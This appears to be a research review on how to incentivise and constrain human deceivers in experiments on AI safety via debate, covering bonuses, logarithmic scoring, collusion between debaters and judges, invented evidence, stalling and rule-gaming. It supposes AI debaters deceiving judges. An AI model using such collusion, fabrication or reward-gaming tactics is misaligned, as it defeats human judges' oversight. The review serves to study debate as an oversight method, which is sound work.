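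Hartwig and Bond measured how much information a speaker's behaviour contains, whether or not a judge uses it. They combined 144 samples, with 9,380 liars and truth-tellers, from studies that had used several cues together to predict who was lying. These predictions were right nearly 70% of the time. The samples ranged from speakers with no motivation beyond the experimenter's instruction to highly motivated ones, and some of the lies involved strong emotion. They found that accuracy was stable across settings, whereas the critics' view implies that it should have been higher for the more motivated and emotional liars.

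Findings from the Israeli word game, which used small payments, fit this result. Shuster and colleagues recorded speakers' facial muscle activity and trained software to distinguish each person's lies from their truths. With the settings that worked best for each person, the software was right 73.0% of the time in the unpaid stage and 73.7% in the paid stage, which was not a significant difference.

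Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, finds many inconsistencies in the experimental record. In some studies that the meta-analyses omitted, motivation both harmed and improved liars' verbal and non-verbal performance, and it sometimes affected truth-tellers the most. She adds that researchers have often raised motivation with large payments or threats of bad consequences, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from wanting to succeed, from the money or from the threat.

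Burgoon proposes that motivation improves people's performance on tasks they have practised and worsens it on tasks they haven't, until emotion becomes strong enough to make everyone worse. The point at which performance collapses should depend on skill and experience. This is a prediction rather than a finding. If it is correct, a bonus would help experienced debaters more than newcomers, and a very large bonus could make some deceivers worse even when they are writing.

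### Typed lies

The evidence closest to written debate is in *The Motivational Enhancement Effect*, by Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha (2005). They put 148 students into 74 pairs of strangers, who discussed topics such as a recent mistake or their most unpleasant job. Some pairs talked face to face and others typed to each other on computers. In each pair, the sender had about five minutes to plan, then had to lie about two topics and tell the truth about two others. The receiver did not know about these instructions during the conversation. Students who typed could edit each message before sending it.

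The researchers raised the stakes with a false claim rather than money. They told a random half of the senders that research had shown lying ability to be a good predictor of success in jobs and friendships, so it was important to convince their partner. The other senders received only the instruction to lie. Afterwards, the senders rated how important it had been to deceive their partner. Those who had heard the claim gave an average rating of 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among the rest, so the manipulation worked but was fairly mild.

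Sender and receiver then each rated, from 0 to 10, how truthful the sender had been on each topic. The gap between the two ratings measured how badly the receiver had misjudged the sender. Receivers misjudged motivated senders significantly more than unmotivated ones when the pairs typed, but motivation made no significant difference when they talked face to face.

The published test statistic for typed conversations implies an effect of about one standard deviation, much larger than the 0.17 in the meta-analysis. But that estimate comes from only about 35 pairs, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it.

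The measure doesn't isolate the lies, because it averages over the honest and dishonest topics. It also depends on how senders rated themselves, and motivated senders rated themselves as less truthful overall. A receiver who gave every sender a 7 could appear to have misjudged the motivated senders more, even if those senders were no more convincing.

A separate analysis avoids both problems by using only the receivers' ratings and comparing lies with truths. In typed conversations, receivers rated unmotivated senders as less truthful when they were lying, but gave motivated senders about the same ratings for lies and truths. Face to face, the pattern was reversed, and the ratings differed only when the sender was motivated. This supports the hypothesis, but less firmly than Woodworth and colleagues suggest. They report p < 0.01 for the reversal, but their statistic, F(1, 66) = 4.23, gives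 p ≈ 0.04.

The same three researchers later published a journal article on medium and motivation, *See No Evil* (Hancock, Woodworth and Goorha, 2010). The two publications may share participants, in which case they would not be independent replications.

The transcript experiment by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis also suggests that motivation can improve the words of a lie, even when the liar can't edit them. The liars spoke, and the judges read verbatim transcripts. The ability to edit may still add to the benefit. Woodworth and colleagues say they can't tell whether liars who typed benefited from having more time, from being able to edit, or from something else. They suggest showing typists a transcript of messages that people had originally spoken, or giving people who talk face to face as much time to prepare as typists get.

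### Whether motivated liars worked harder

The ratings of importance show that motivated senders cared somewhat more about succeeding, but they don't measure how much effort the senders made.

Woodworth and colleagues summarise a linguistic analysis of the typed conversations. It found that motivated liars avoided causal phrases that might have led to detection, while unmotivated liars tended to use simpler techniques such as plain negation. Receivers also asked motivated liars fewer questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less suspicion.

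Dishonest consultants at New York University had a similar choice between flatly denying things and appearing to cooperate. Appearing to cooperate takes more thought, but it could shorten the session. If a well-made story raises fewer questions, the judge may stop before reaching the passage that would have exposed it.

The language analysis is only indirect evidence of effort, because a careful lie may come from someone who worked on it for ten minutes or from someone who lies easily. The researchers assigned motivation at random, so talent for lying shouldn't differ much between the groups on average, but with fewer than 20 typing pairs in each, chance differences could be considerable.

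These conversations also differ from a debate in important ways. Senders lied about their own lives, and receivers had no way to check what they said. Receivers were trusting, giving the lies an average rating of 6.9 out of 10 and the truths 7.7. They didn't learn that their partner might have lied until they were asked for their ratings. A debate judge expects a lie from the start and can test it against quotations and the opponent's arguments. Consultancy is a closer match because nobody contradicts the liar, but its judges are also alert to lying.

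### Stakes that a laboratory can't offer

All these stakes are tiny compared with those of a fraudster or a defendant. Zheng and colleagues cite fraud losses of $5.8 billion among 2.8 million Americans in 2021, or about $2,000 per victim. They offered £5 per point, which was already more than they could afford, so at the end of the study they had some participants play an extra guessing trial that reduced their bonuses. This might work once, but debaters who took part for months would soon stop believing in the advertised prize.

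Losses are even harder to arrange than prizes. An experimenter can't ethically threaten participants with prison or dismissal, and taking away a bonus is a poor substitute. This matters because Frank and Ekman give particular weight to the possibility of punishment. Woodworth and colleagues accept that their senders, who were told only that lying was a valuable skill, may not have responded as people do when they fear the consequences.

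The gap is probably less serious for debate experiments than for research on police interviews. The experimenter needs someone who rereads the story for a usable quotation and prepares for the obvious objection, and that person doesn't have to be afraid. A moderate reward might be enough to motivate this work, even if it could never reproduce a defendant's state of mind. None of these studies shows how large the reward would have to be.

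Hartwig and Bond note that the motivated speakers in the 2006 meta-analysis included suspects whom police were interrogating in serious criminal cases. The finding that motivation brought no overall gain in accuracy therefore comes from people with far more to lose as well as from students.

Burgoon describes a study of people who feigned distress over their missing children. They had trouble faking sadness, and expressions of happiness slipped out. They also said less and spoke more tentatively than honest people, which counts against the idea that motivation improves a liar's words. Acting out grief may have left them with less attention for what they were saying, a problem that someone typing an argument wouldn't have. Extreme stakes might also harm the words themselves, as Burgoon's account of emotional flooding would predict.

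Field studies have a more basic weakness: researchers must work out who lied, usually from confessions, convictions or evidence that emerged later. Liars whom nobody exposed are either missing from the sample or counted as truth-tellers. The liars who are identified may be unusually bad at lying, so the study can make high-stakes lies look easier to detect than they are. Field studies also lack random assignment, and Burgoon points out that honest people in the same situation may be just as distressed.

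In a debate experiment, unlike in a field study, the researchers know who is lying but the liar has little to lose. Field studies suggest that extreme pressure may change how people lie. But experimenters can't use them to calculate how much to correct a judge's accuracy in written debates, because the studies mostly concern spoken lies about the liar's own conduct.

### What carries over to written debate

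Higher stakes do make some people lie more often, but that matters only where people choose whether to lie, as in open consultancy.

Motivated people plausibly also work harder at written lies. The evidence is the change in language in one experiment and senders' reports that success mattered more to them. None of these studies timed the writing or counted revisions.

There is somewhat better evidence that readers find motivated liars more convincing. The transcript experiment and the typed conversations both support this, but the typed-conversation study was small and the liar had no opponent in either. In consultancy, more motivated deceivers would probably have fooled judges more often than the 40% at New York University, though nobody can yet estimate how much more often. The prediction is less certain for debate, because a better lie may still fail once the honest debater answers it.

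Laboratory evidence that highly motivated liars are easier to catch comes from judges who could observe the liars' non-verbal behaviour, and even then motivation raised accuracy by only a point or two. In writing, a deceiver can give away little except through the argument itself, so an experimenter can't defend weak incentives by arguing that a more motivated liar would have been easier to catch.

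## Paying people to fool a judge

An experimenter can pay an assigned deceiver a success bonus for each judge who accepts the deceiver's answer. The experimenter can also use flat pay, a prize for the best liar, a place on a leaderboard, or a penalty when the judge catches a lie. These schemes encourage different amounts of effort and different kinds of lies, so two deceivers who work equally hard may produce different deception rates because they were rewarded differently.

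### What the reading experiments paid

In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid writers $18 per story and estimated that each story took an hour. A writer produced about 14 arguments per story, roughly half of them for false answers. Five judges answered each question after seeing an argument for each option. For every judge who chose the writer's answer, the writer earned $0.10 if the answer was true and $0.50 if it was false. The researchers set a higher rate for false answers because they are harder to argue for convincingly. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story and ranged from $2.90 to $15.30.

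The two-turn study kept the $18 base and raised the bonuses. Parrish and colleagues used three judges per question and let them abstain. A deceiver earned $0.75 for an abstention or a wrong answer. The judges who determined the bonuses read the arguments and rebuttals and could then check them against the story for up to five minutes. The average bonus was $7.20 per story.

At New York University, the reward for deceiving a judge was a place on a leaderboard. Judges received hourly pay regardless of their scores. The same university employees also debated, so the university probably paid them hourly for debating too.

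| Study | Base pay | Reward for the deceiver | Reward for the honest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | $18 per story | $0.50 per judge | $0.10 per judge |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | $18 per story | $0.75 per judge who chose the false answer or abstained | $0.20 per judge |
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly for judging, and probably for debating | Logarithmic score and a rank among deceivers | Logarithmic score and a rank among honest debaters |

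Researchers studying persuasion have also paid participants by results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) rewarded human persuaders when quiz takers gave the answer they had been promoting. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) tied a larger share of compensation to how well participants argued for an assigned view. Half of their compensation, whether money or course credit, depended on performance, and three-quarters of that half (37.5% of the total) depended on their peers' votes for the best argument and for the person who did not seem to be pretending.

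In both studies by Parrish and colleagues, the bonus was about 29% of what a writer earned before fees. This figure overstates the incentive, because even a fairly lazy writer would have received much of the bonus.

### Two null results

Both null results come from comparisons with judges who saw no arguments. In the single-turn study, 194 online workers answered questions under three conditions, all with the same 90-second limit. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations the writers had selected, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the false answer, accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments does not seem to have improved it further.

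In the two-turn study, all the judges saw quotations and had up to five minutes for each judgment. Under the initial payment scheme, judges who saw no arguments answered correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who read arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

Low effort by the deceivers can't easily explain these results, because the arguments for the true answers should then have stood out, and judges who read both sides should have done better. If the deceivers had tried harder, reading both sides might have made judges less accurate instead of having no detectable effect. Low effort by the honest writers is a more plausible explanation, because in the single-turn study they earned only a fifth as much per judge as the deceivers did.

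Michael and colleagues offer other reasons why debate helped their judges but not those in the single-turn study. Their judges could question the debaters and could not skim the story. The researchers also point to a difference in incentives. At New York University a debate could always continue for another round, so a deceiver had to expect the opponent to attack any claim. Writers in the single-turn study were offered a larger cash bonus, but they never had to defend a claim, so they could safely use a lie that one question would have exposed.

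### What a better lie was worth

Suppose a writer in the single-turn study works harder on the false answers and raises the deception rate by ten percentage points. The average writer produced 14.2 arguments per story. Counting half of these as arguments for false answers gives 7.1, and five judges for each makes 35.5 verdicts. A ten-point rise would fool 3.55 more judges and earn the writer $1.78, about 10% of base pay. Parrish and colleagues later removed some ambiguous questions. With the 13.3 arguments per story that remain in the published dataset, the writer would earn an extra $1.66, or about 9%.

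The average bonus of $7.43 can also be used to roughly estimate the initial deception rate. If half of the arguments were false and every judge chose one answer, judges were right about 73% of the time and deceived about 27% of the time. About $4.85 of that bonus would then have come from false answers. The ten-point rise would take the deception rate from 27% to 37%, a large improvement for $1.78.

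A writer who spends an hour on a story earns about $25 before fees. At that rate, $1.78 pays for just over four minutes of extra work, or about 35 seconds for each false argument. That is very little time if producing a better lie means rereading the story for a usable quotation. A writer who cared only about money would do better to finish quickly and start the next story.

Paying per story adds to this problem. A writer who finishes in 45 minutes instead of an hour raises their base pay from $18 to $24 an hour. This gain is certain, but the extra bonus depends on judges the writer never meets. With 35.5 verdicts and a deception rate of 27%, the bonus for false answers would typically vary by about $1.30 from one story to the next by chance alone. It would vary more if judges tend to agree about the same question, so a writer could work much harder on one story and see no clear reward.

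Suppose, for illustration, that spending ten extra minutes on each false argument would raise the deception rate by ten points. The 71 minutes of extra work would be worth about $30 at the writer's usual rate. To cover that, the researchers would have to raise the bonus from $0.50 to about $8.50 for each judge fooled. At a deception rate of 37%, they would owe more than $110 per story for the false arguments alone.

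The two-turn study paid a 50% higher bonus per judge than the single-turn study, but it had fewer judges. Writers had 10 to 14 questions per story. With 12 questions, half of them requiring a defence of the false answer, and three judges per question, a ten-point rise was worth $1.35. That is 7.5% of base pay, less than in the single-turn study.

This calculation covers only the financial incentive, and the writers may have tried harder than the money alone gave them reason to. They had passed a competitive selection, could see how their arguments had performed, and may have wanted more work or taken pride in writing well. In the single-turn study, they were not told which answers were false, so the higher rate could direct their effort only as far as they could work this out themselves. Whatever their other motives, a $7.43 bonus is not evidence that the deceivers were highly motivated.

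### How much effort money buys

Economists have tested how pay affects effort in many tasks, though not in writing deceptive arguments for a debate. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments comparing levels of performance pay. Most often, higher pay did not change average performance. Higher pay did often help in tasks where more effort improves results, such as judgment, recall and clerical work. It helped less when people lacked the knowledge or skill the task required, which Camerer and Hogarth call cognitive capital.

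Writing a lie probably requires both effort and skill. A bonus may encourage a deceiver to reread the story and find more evidence. But a deceiver who can't imagine how the judge will interpret that evidence may gain little from another half hour of work, even for a large bonus.

Small bonuses can lower performance. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) gave 160 students a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received nothing extra answered 28.4 correctly on average, compared with 23.1 for those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer and about 34 for those who earned one or three shekels. One explanation is that a tiny payment makes students see the task as a badly paid job rather than a favour to the experimenter.

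*What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reports a much larger experiment that found no such drop. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. They received a dollar for taking part.

| Extra pay | Average points | Increase over no extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 24% |
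| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | 33% |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | 43% |

A bonus of two cents in total raised effort by about a quarter, and raising the rate from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points added only another 7%. Whether a small bonus helps or harms therefore seems to depend on the task and the people. Students who volunteer to debate because they enjoy it may be more like Gneezy and Rustichini's students than like online workers who already think of the task as a job.

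The key-pressers all worked for the same ten minutes, so trying harder took no extra time. The people writing for Parrish and colleagues could stop whenever they liked, and trying harder meant earning less per hour. This may be why a bonus of a few cents worked so well for key-pressing while $1.78 looks inadequate for writing. If an experimenter pays deceivers by the hour for a session of fixed length, a modest bonus no longer has to outweigh what they would gain by leaving early.

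The two-turn study provides some evidence that people in debate experiments respond to small payments, though the evidence is about judges. At first, judges earned 60 cents for a fully confident correct answer, lost 60 cents for a fully confident wrong one, and earned 15 cents for abstaining. Parrish and colleagues thought judges were abstaining too rarely, so they changed these amounts to 45, 55 and 20 cents. Among judges who saw only the first round of arguments, abstentions rose from 6.8% to 26.1%. But the researchers also told the judges that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong, and that they would not lose their place for abstaining often. They also didn't assign the two payment schemes at random, so the rise can't be attributed to the payments alone.

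### Safe lies and bold lies

A reward can also change *how* a deceiver lies. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by log₂(*p*), where *p* is the judge's final probability for the debater's answer. The score is zero if the judge is certain of that answer and falls by one each time the probability halves, so 50% gives −1 and 25% gives −2.

The judge's score depends on the probability assigned to the true answer in the same way, but loses 0.05 each time the judge chooses to continue. This is a proper scoring rule, so judges maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, a judge who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being true expects a score of −0.88 by reporting 70% and −1.10 by exaggerating to 90%.

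The same formula discourages a deceiver from taking risks. A safe lie, such as a cautious reading of an ambiguous passage, might always lead the judge to give the false answer a 30% probability. A bold lie, such as flatly denying that an event took place, might lead the judge to give it 90% if the lie succeeds and 5% if it fails, with both outcomes equally likely. The safe lie scores −1.74, while the bold lie scores either −0.15 or −4.32, for an average of −2.24. A deceiver who wants a high average score should therefore choose the safe lie, even though the bold one gives the false answer a higher average probability (47.5%).

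Other rewards change the choice:

| Reward | Safe lie | Bold lie, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −1.74 | −2.24 | Safe |
| $10 multiplied by the judge's probability | $3.00 | $4.75 | Bold |
| $10 if the judge chooses the false answer | $0 | $5.00 | Bold |
| $10 if the judge chooses the false answer, minus $12 if the judge ends at 5% | $0 | −$1.00 | Safe |

With flat pay, the deceiver earns the same either way and might choose whichever lie takes less work.

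A judge who gives the false answer a 30% probability still chooses the true one, so the safe lie has a deception rate of 0% and the bold lie a rate of 50%. If an experimenter rewards deceivers with a logarithmic score but reports how often judges chose correctly, the reported figure does not measure what the deceivers had an incentive to maximise. This mismatch might explain some of the 84% accuracy in the New York University debates, but nobody knows how much, because the debaters may never have thought about the formula in this way.

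The logarithmic score does have an advantage when the deceiver is losing. Moving the judge from 5% to 10% earns one point, the same as moving the judge from 40% to 80%. With a bonus for winning outright, a deceiver whose judge has fallen to 5% has little chance of earning it and may stop trying. The debaters at New York University could see the judge's probabilities after every turn, so they knew when they were losing, but the score still gave them a reason to continue.

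Michael and colleagues deliberately did not penalize debaters for extra rounds, because a debater who expected to lose might then make a worse argument just to end the debate sooner. Debaters still had some reason to be brief, since the judge was penalized for extra rounds and might lose patience.

A single very low probability can greatly reduce an average score. The deceiver in the debate about the Russian spy Pashkov, whose judge finished at 99% for the true answer, would have scored −6.64. The consultant who left the judge at 60% for the false answer would have scored −0.74. If the losing deceiver had left judges at 50% in nine other debates, the Pashkov debate would have lowered their average from −1 to −1.56. The judges' own scores in human consultancy show the same effect. They chose correctly 74% of the time, but their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have earned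 by staying at 50% and stopping immediately. Part of this was due to the length penalty, and much of the rest to confident mistakes.

A deceiver with a bad average might therefore become very cautious, while a bonus for winning would encourage them to try something daring after a loss. If the experimenter wants to know the worst that deceivers can do to a judge's verdicts, rewarding wins is the more direct choice. If a future user would act on the judge's probability, rewarding changes in that probability makes more sense.

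### Leaderboards, prizes and penalties

Michael and colleagues ranked participants separately as judges, honest debaters and deceivers. This was sensible because deceivers had a harder job, so a combined leaderboard would have put people who had often been assigned the true answer at the top. Someone could lose most of their debates and still rank first among deceivers.

A leaderboard costs almost nothing, but its effect depends on how much people care about their rank. DellaVigna and Pope told some unpaid workers that they would later see how they compared with others. These workers scored 1,761 points, 16% more than those not told this but well below those who earned a cent per 100 points. University debaters who know one another and enjoy competing probably care more about rank than anonymous workers pressing keys. But people may try less hard if they are near the bottom or have a comfortable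 lead. Someone may also rank low because their questions were unusually hard to lie about.

A larger cash prize for the best liar creates similar problems. In *Deceptive Intentions*, Ströfer, Noordzij and colleagues (2015) promised €100 to the best liar and €50 to the second best. Fifty students answered simple questions about photographs of faces, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, while sensors measured changes in their skin's electrical conductivity. The researchers said that a lie-detection expert was watching over a webcam and would choose the winners, but they actually distributed the money among the participants after the experiment.

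The prizes came to only €3 per student, so the budget was less generous than the headline figures suggested. It is unknown whether the prizes made anyone lie better, because every student was promised the same prizes and there was no group without them for comparison. Students also received no feedback on their performance. A student who expected forty others to lie better had little reason to try. Students who expected to compete for first place had a reason to take risks, because finishing third paid no more than finishing last.

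A false promise of a prize is also difficult to repeat. Participants in a long debate experiment would talk to one another and expect to hear who had won. If nobody had, they would be less likely to believe the next promise. An experimenter who offers a prize in this setting needs to award it and to say beforehand how they will decide who lied best.

Penalties bring deceivers' incentives closer to those of a liar with something to lose, but they also make deceivers more cautious. Suppose inventing a fact raises a deceiver's chance of winning a $10 bonus from 20% to 40%, but the judge catches the invention 30% of the time. The invention adds $2 to the deceiver's expected winnings, so a fine above about $6.70 for being caught makes it unprofitable. The deceiver will then switch to selective quotation or vague language, and the experiment won't show how judges handle outright fabrication.

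Someone also has to decide what counts as a lie. If the judge decides, a skilled opponent can get the deceiver fined by making an honest misreading look deliberate. If the researchers decide afterwards, deceivers can't predict the fine and may avoid anything risky. In most debates, a deceiver whom the judge catches in an obvious lie already loses the verdict, so a separate fine is useful mainly when the experimenter wants to represent real deceivers who would face punishment even after winning.

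### How bonuses distort the honest role

Paying deceivers more per judge than honest participants may unintentionally weaken the honest side. In the single-turn study, raising the persuasion rate of true arguments by ten points earned a writer about 36 cents per story, compared with $1.78 for false ones. Writers with limited time therefore had a financial reason to focus on the answers that seemed false. Doing so would raise the deception rate both by improving the false arguments and by weakening the true ones.

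Paying deceivers a higher rate makes sense if an hour of extra work on a false answer persuades fewer judges than an hour on a true one, because the higher rate makes the hour equally worthwhile. But the researchers' reason was simply that arguing for a false answer is harder, and an experimenter can compensate for difficulty with a fixed payment instead. If both sides earned $0.50 for each judge they persuaded, and judges were right 73% of the time, honest writers would earn about $1.83 per question from five judges and deceivers about $0.68. Adding $1.15 for every false answer, whatever the judges decided, would equalize average earnings and still give both sides the same reward for each additional judge.

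If writers received that payment before writing, they would know which answers were false. In a study that withholds this information, the researchers would have to pay it after the writing is done.

Leaderboards can also cause neglect if someone tries to become the best deceiver and stops caring about the other lists. A participant at New York University who did this would have lowered only their honest score. An experimenter could discourage this by ranking people on their average position across all roles.

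### Collusion between debaters

Unequal bonuses also create an opportunity for collusion. In the single-turn study, the two writers who argued about a question received a combined $0.50 for each judge who was wrong and $0.10 for each judge who was right. With five judges, they could gain up to $2 per question by agreeing to let the false answer win and sharing the money. There is no sign that anyone did this, and freelancers working separately would have found it hard to arrange, though it would be easier for people who sit in the same room every week.

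Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain always equals the other's loss. The debaters therefore can't both profit from an agreement about the verdict. Paying a fixed amount to the winner makes a debate zero-sum, and so does dividing a fixed amount between the debaters in proportion to the judge's probabilities.

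Under the logarithmic score, the two debaters' average depends on how confident the judge ends up. If the judge ends at 90% for the true answer, the honest debater scores −0.15 and the deceiver −3.32, an average of −1.74. If the judge ends at 50%, both score −1. Two people who often debated each other and swapped sides could therefore both improve their overall averages by always leaving the judge undecided. Separate leaderboards make this less attractive, because −1 would be a poor score among honest debaters. Debaters also couldn't see whom they were facing, so a deal would have been hard to arrange.

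A judge can also collude with a deceiver, who can offer to return the favour later if the same people take turns as debaters and judges. Judges at New York University would have lost little by accepting such an offer, since a wrong verdict lowered their rank but not their pay. Larger bonuses for deceivers would make it more important to hide participants' identities, especially if judges still earned a flat hourly rate.

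### Invented evidence and attacks on the rules

A success bonus rewards any method of persuading the judge, including making things up. In the reading experiments, deceivers could not invent quotations, but they could misrepresent what real ones meant. In a debate about medicine or physics with no agreed source text, a paid deceiver might invent an experiment, and the honest debater might be unable to disprove it before the session ended.

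If a future judge could look up every citation, a deceiver who wins with an invented one has exploited a gap in the experiment. But if the judge could not, forbidding invented citations would make the deceiver unrealistically weak.

Debaters can also win without improving their arguments. Kovařík and Carey note that even their very simple model of debate includes incentives to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing. They describe an extension in which the judge's attempt to check a fact sometimes bypasses the debate and determines the rewards directly. The equivalent in a human experiment would be a debater who influences the verdict outside the transcript, perhaps by messaging the judge privately.

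Several rules at New York University blocked such routes. For instance, judges could not use the debaters' writing times as a clue, and no participant could judge two questions about the same story. These rules matter more as the bonus grows, because participants have more reason to look for any remaining gaps.

In the two-turn study, an abstention paid the deceiver as much as a wrong answer, so a writer could succeed by making the question seem unclear enough to leave the judge unsure, without building a convincing case for the false answer. Parrish and colleagues also worried that, because the bonus depended only on the judge's choice, writers might improve the original argument for their side and ignore the one they had to rebut. In a sample they checked, 90% of rebuttals supporting true answers and 85% of those supporting false answers clearly responded to the assigned argument.

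*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* dealt with this kind of problem by telling participants that winning required both making the best argument and seeming sincere, so that neither a dry list of facts nor a good performance without arguments would be enough. A debate experimenter could similarly make part of the bonus depend on answering the opponent's main point. But deceivers might then focus on meeting that requirement at the expense of fooling the judge, which is what the experimenter wanted to measure.

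### The judge's pay

A deceiver's success also depends on how carefully the judge reads. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) paid judges $4.50 for about 15 minutes and another $0.50 for choosing the right side, so a judge who became ten percentage points more accurate earned only five cents more on average. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid judges $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, keeping the base low and the bonus large to discourage guessing.

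A guess is still right half the time, so a judge who guessed after 20 seconds would earn an average of 35 cents per question, or $63 an hour. A careful judge who took 90 seconds and was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour. The bonus alone could not prevent guessing. Parrish and colleagues also mixed in easy questions, about one in ten, and excluded workers who got too many wrong. Only 6.2% of workers were excluded this way, which suggests that most were reading properly.

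Pay can also differ between the protocols an experiment compares. Carro and colleagues paid judges an average of £11.48 an hour in their consultancy experiment and £16.93 and £19.63 in two debate experiments, partly because they revised their estimates of how long the tasks took. The higher pay might have made debate judges more attentive, but the results don't show that it did. If deceivers' bonuses differed between debate and consultancy in the same way, a gap in deception rates could be due to the money rather than the presence of an opponent.

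## Time limits, expertise and practice

Good pay does little to help a deceiver who has three minutes to invent a lie, or who has never tried to fool a judge. Experimenters control how much time and experience deceivers have by setting the limits and by choosing and training the participants.

### Time to build a lie

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. In Wright and colleagues' opinion game, players waited an average of 4.6 seconds before giving a true opinion and 6.5 seconds before giving a false one, and they rated lying as mentally harder. The gap may be larger in a written debate, because an honest debater looks for the passage that settles the question, while a deceiver has to find one that could be misread to support a false answer and then guess what the opponent will quote against it.

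Michael and colleagues released both speeches together so that a delay wouldn't give away the dishonest debater. Without this rule, a deceiver might have done better to write something quickly than to spend half an hour rereading the story. Michael and colleagues don't report how much longer the dishonest debaters took.

Participants at New York University could otherwise log in and write whenever they liked, although the researchers asked them to work at set times each week to keep debates moving. In the debate about the spy Pashkov, the judge apologised for a mistake made "last week", so the deceiver apparently had days to think between speeches.

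The writers in the single-turn study had much less time if they worked at the expected pace. Parrish and colleagues estimated an hour per story, and most stories were about 5,000 words long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 20 minutes for the story, leaving 40 minutes for about 14 arguments, or less than three minutes each. In that time, a writer could produce 500 characters and pick some quotations, but could hardly compare several false readings and choose the best.

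An equal time limit can still favour the honest debater. If an honest speech takes six minutes to prepare and a good dishonest one takes fifteen, a ten-minute limit weakens only the dishonest speech. Judges will then look more accurate than they would against an AI system that can draft and discard fifty lies in ten minutes. An experimenter who needs a live format can give both debaters as much time as deceivers needed in a pilot.

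In pilots at New York University, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop, with no input from the judge. They were often unsure whether they had answered a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Honest debaters tended to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing their case was. The researchers therefore let the judge decide when to end the debate, and penalized only the judge for extra rounds.

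The judge's penalty for continuing was meant to be small. A judge who is 90% confident gains by continuing even if another round raises that confidence by only two percentage points. Even so, in 25% of the debates that judges got wrong (about six), the judge had stopped after one round, so the deceiver never had to defend their opening speech.

### Length limits and speaking order

A debater at New York University had 750 characters per turn, or roughly 130 words. In the pilots, debaters did not always use all the space that longer limits gave them, and shorter limits sometimes left no room for a complete argument. In the main experiment, the two debaters together used an average of 1,319 of their 1,500 characters per round. Consultants used an average of 1,004 of their 1,500, so the limit probably held back few dishonest consultants, although this average includes honest ones.

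The separate limit on quotations gives a deceiver an excuse to leave things out. The judge saw an average of 3.5% of the story over a whole debate and 5.8% over a whole consultancy, so a dishonest consultant could quote selectively from a story that the judge would mostly never read. In the Pashkov debate, the deceiver said that the passage the judge wanted was too long to quote in full. But the limit doesn't explain why the deceiver ignored the point about the invoice, because quotations could take up only 250 characters of a speech, which left 500 to address it.

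Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI began with free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Under their later rules, a debater had 250 characters for an argument of two to four claims and another 250 for objections to the opponent's argument. Such a tight limit prevents a deceiver from telling an elaborate story, but it can also help the deceiver, because a vague phrase takes only a few words and the honest debater may need a paragraph to explain that it has two meanings.

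Speaking order also affects how hard it is to deceive. At New York University, the debaters gave their opening statements simultaneously, so neither could set the terms of the debate first. This made the deceiver's task harder, because they could not use the honest opening to work out what they had to explain. The writers in the two-turn study had an easier task in this respect, because they read both original arguments before writing a rebuttal. If simultaneous openings work as intended, they make judges more accurate. This is a legitimate effect of the protocol, since an AI debater would face the same rule.

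### Who the deceivers were

| Study | Deceivers | Selection | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 14 freelance writers | Application, then a paid trial | Professional writing |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 10 or 12 freelance writers | Application, then a paid and graded trial | Professional writing, often a degree in a field such as English |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | Mostly recruited from the debate team | At least a year of competitive debating for 15 of them |
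| Barnes and colleagues | Researchers and contractors | Not reported | More knowledge of physics than the judges |

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues received 112 applications and invited 26 people to a trial task. Twenty-four finished it, for $36 each, and 14 became writers. For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues asked applicants about their experience of persuasive writing, particularly about fiction. Fourteen people then wrote 15 rebuttals each, which two graders marked from 1 to 5 on how convincing they were, how useful the quotations were, and how directly they answered the original argument. Everyone hired averaged at least 3.3. (The paper puts the number of writers at ten in one place and twelve in another.)

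A test like this selects good persuasive writers. But the published marking scheme doesn't separately score how well someone defends a false answer, so a person who was excellent at exposing errors but mediocre at disguising them could have passed.

At New York University, the participants who weren't undergraduates were six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. The student's background may have been the closest to the task of making a fixed text support a chosen reading. The six researchers all co-wrote the paper and knew what the experiment was testing. This is a reason to report their results as deceivers separately, although nothing suggests that they held back.

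### Knowledge, argument and lying

An expert deceiver may have knowledge of the subject, skill at argument, or skill at lying, and someone can have any one of these without the others.

Debaters arguing about a hidden story can get the necessary knowledge by reading it carefully, but physics questions require much more expertise. Barnes and colleagues abandoned a question about the behaviour of slinkies because videos showed what happened but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. Debaters who don't understand the true answer can't tell which facts would undermine the false one if they are deceiving, or explain where it goes wrong if they are honest.

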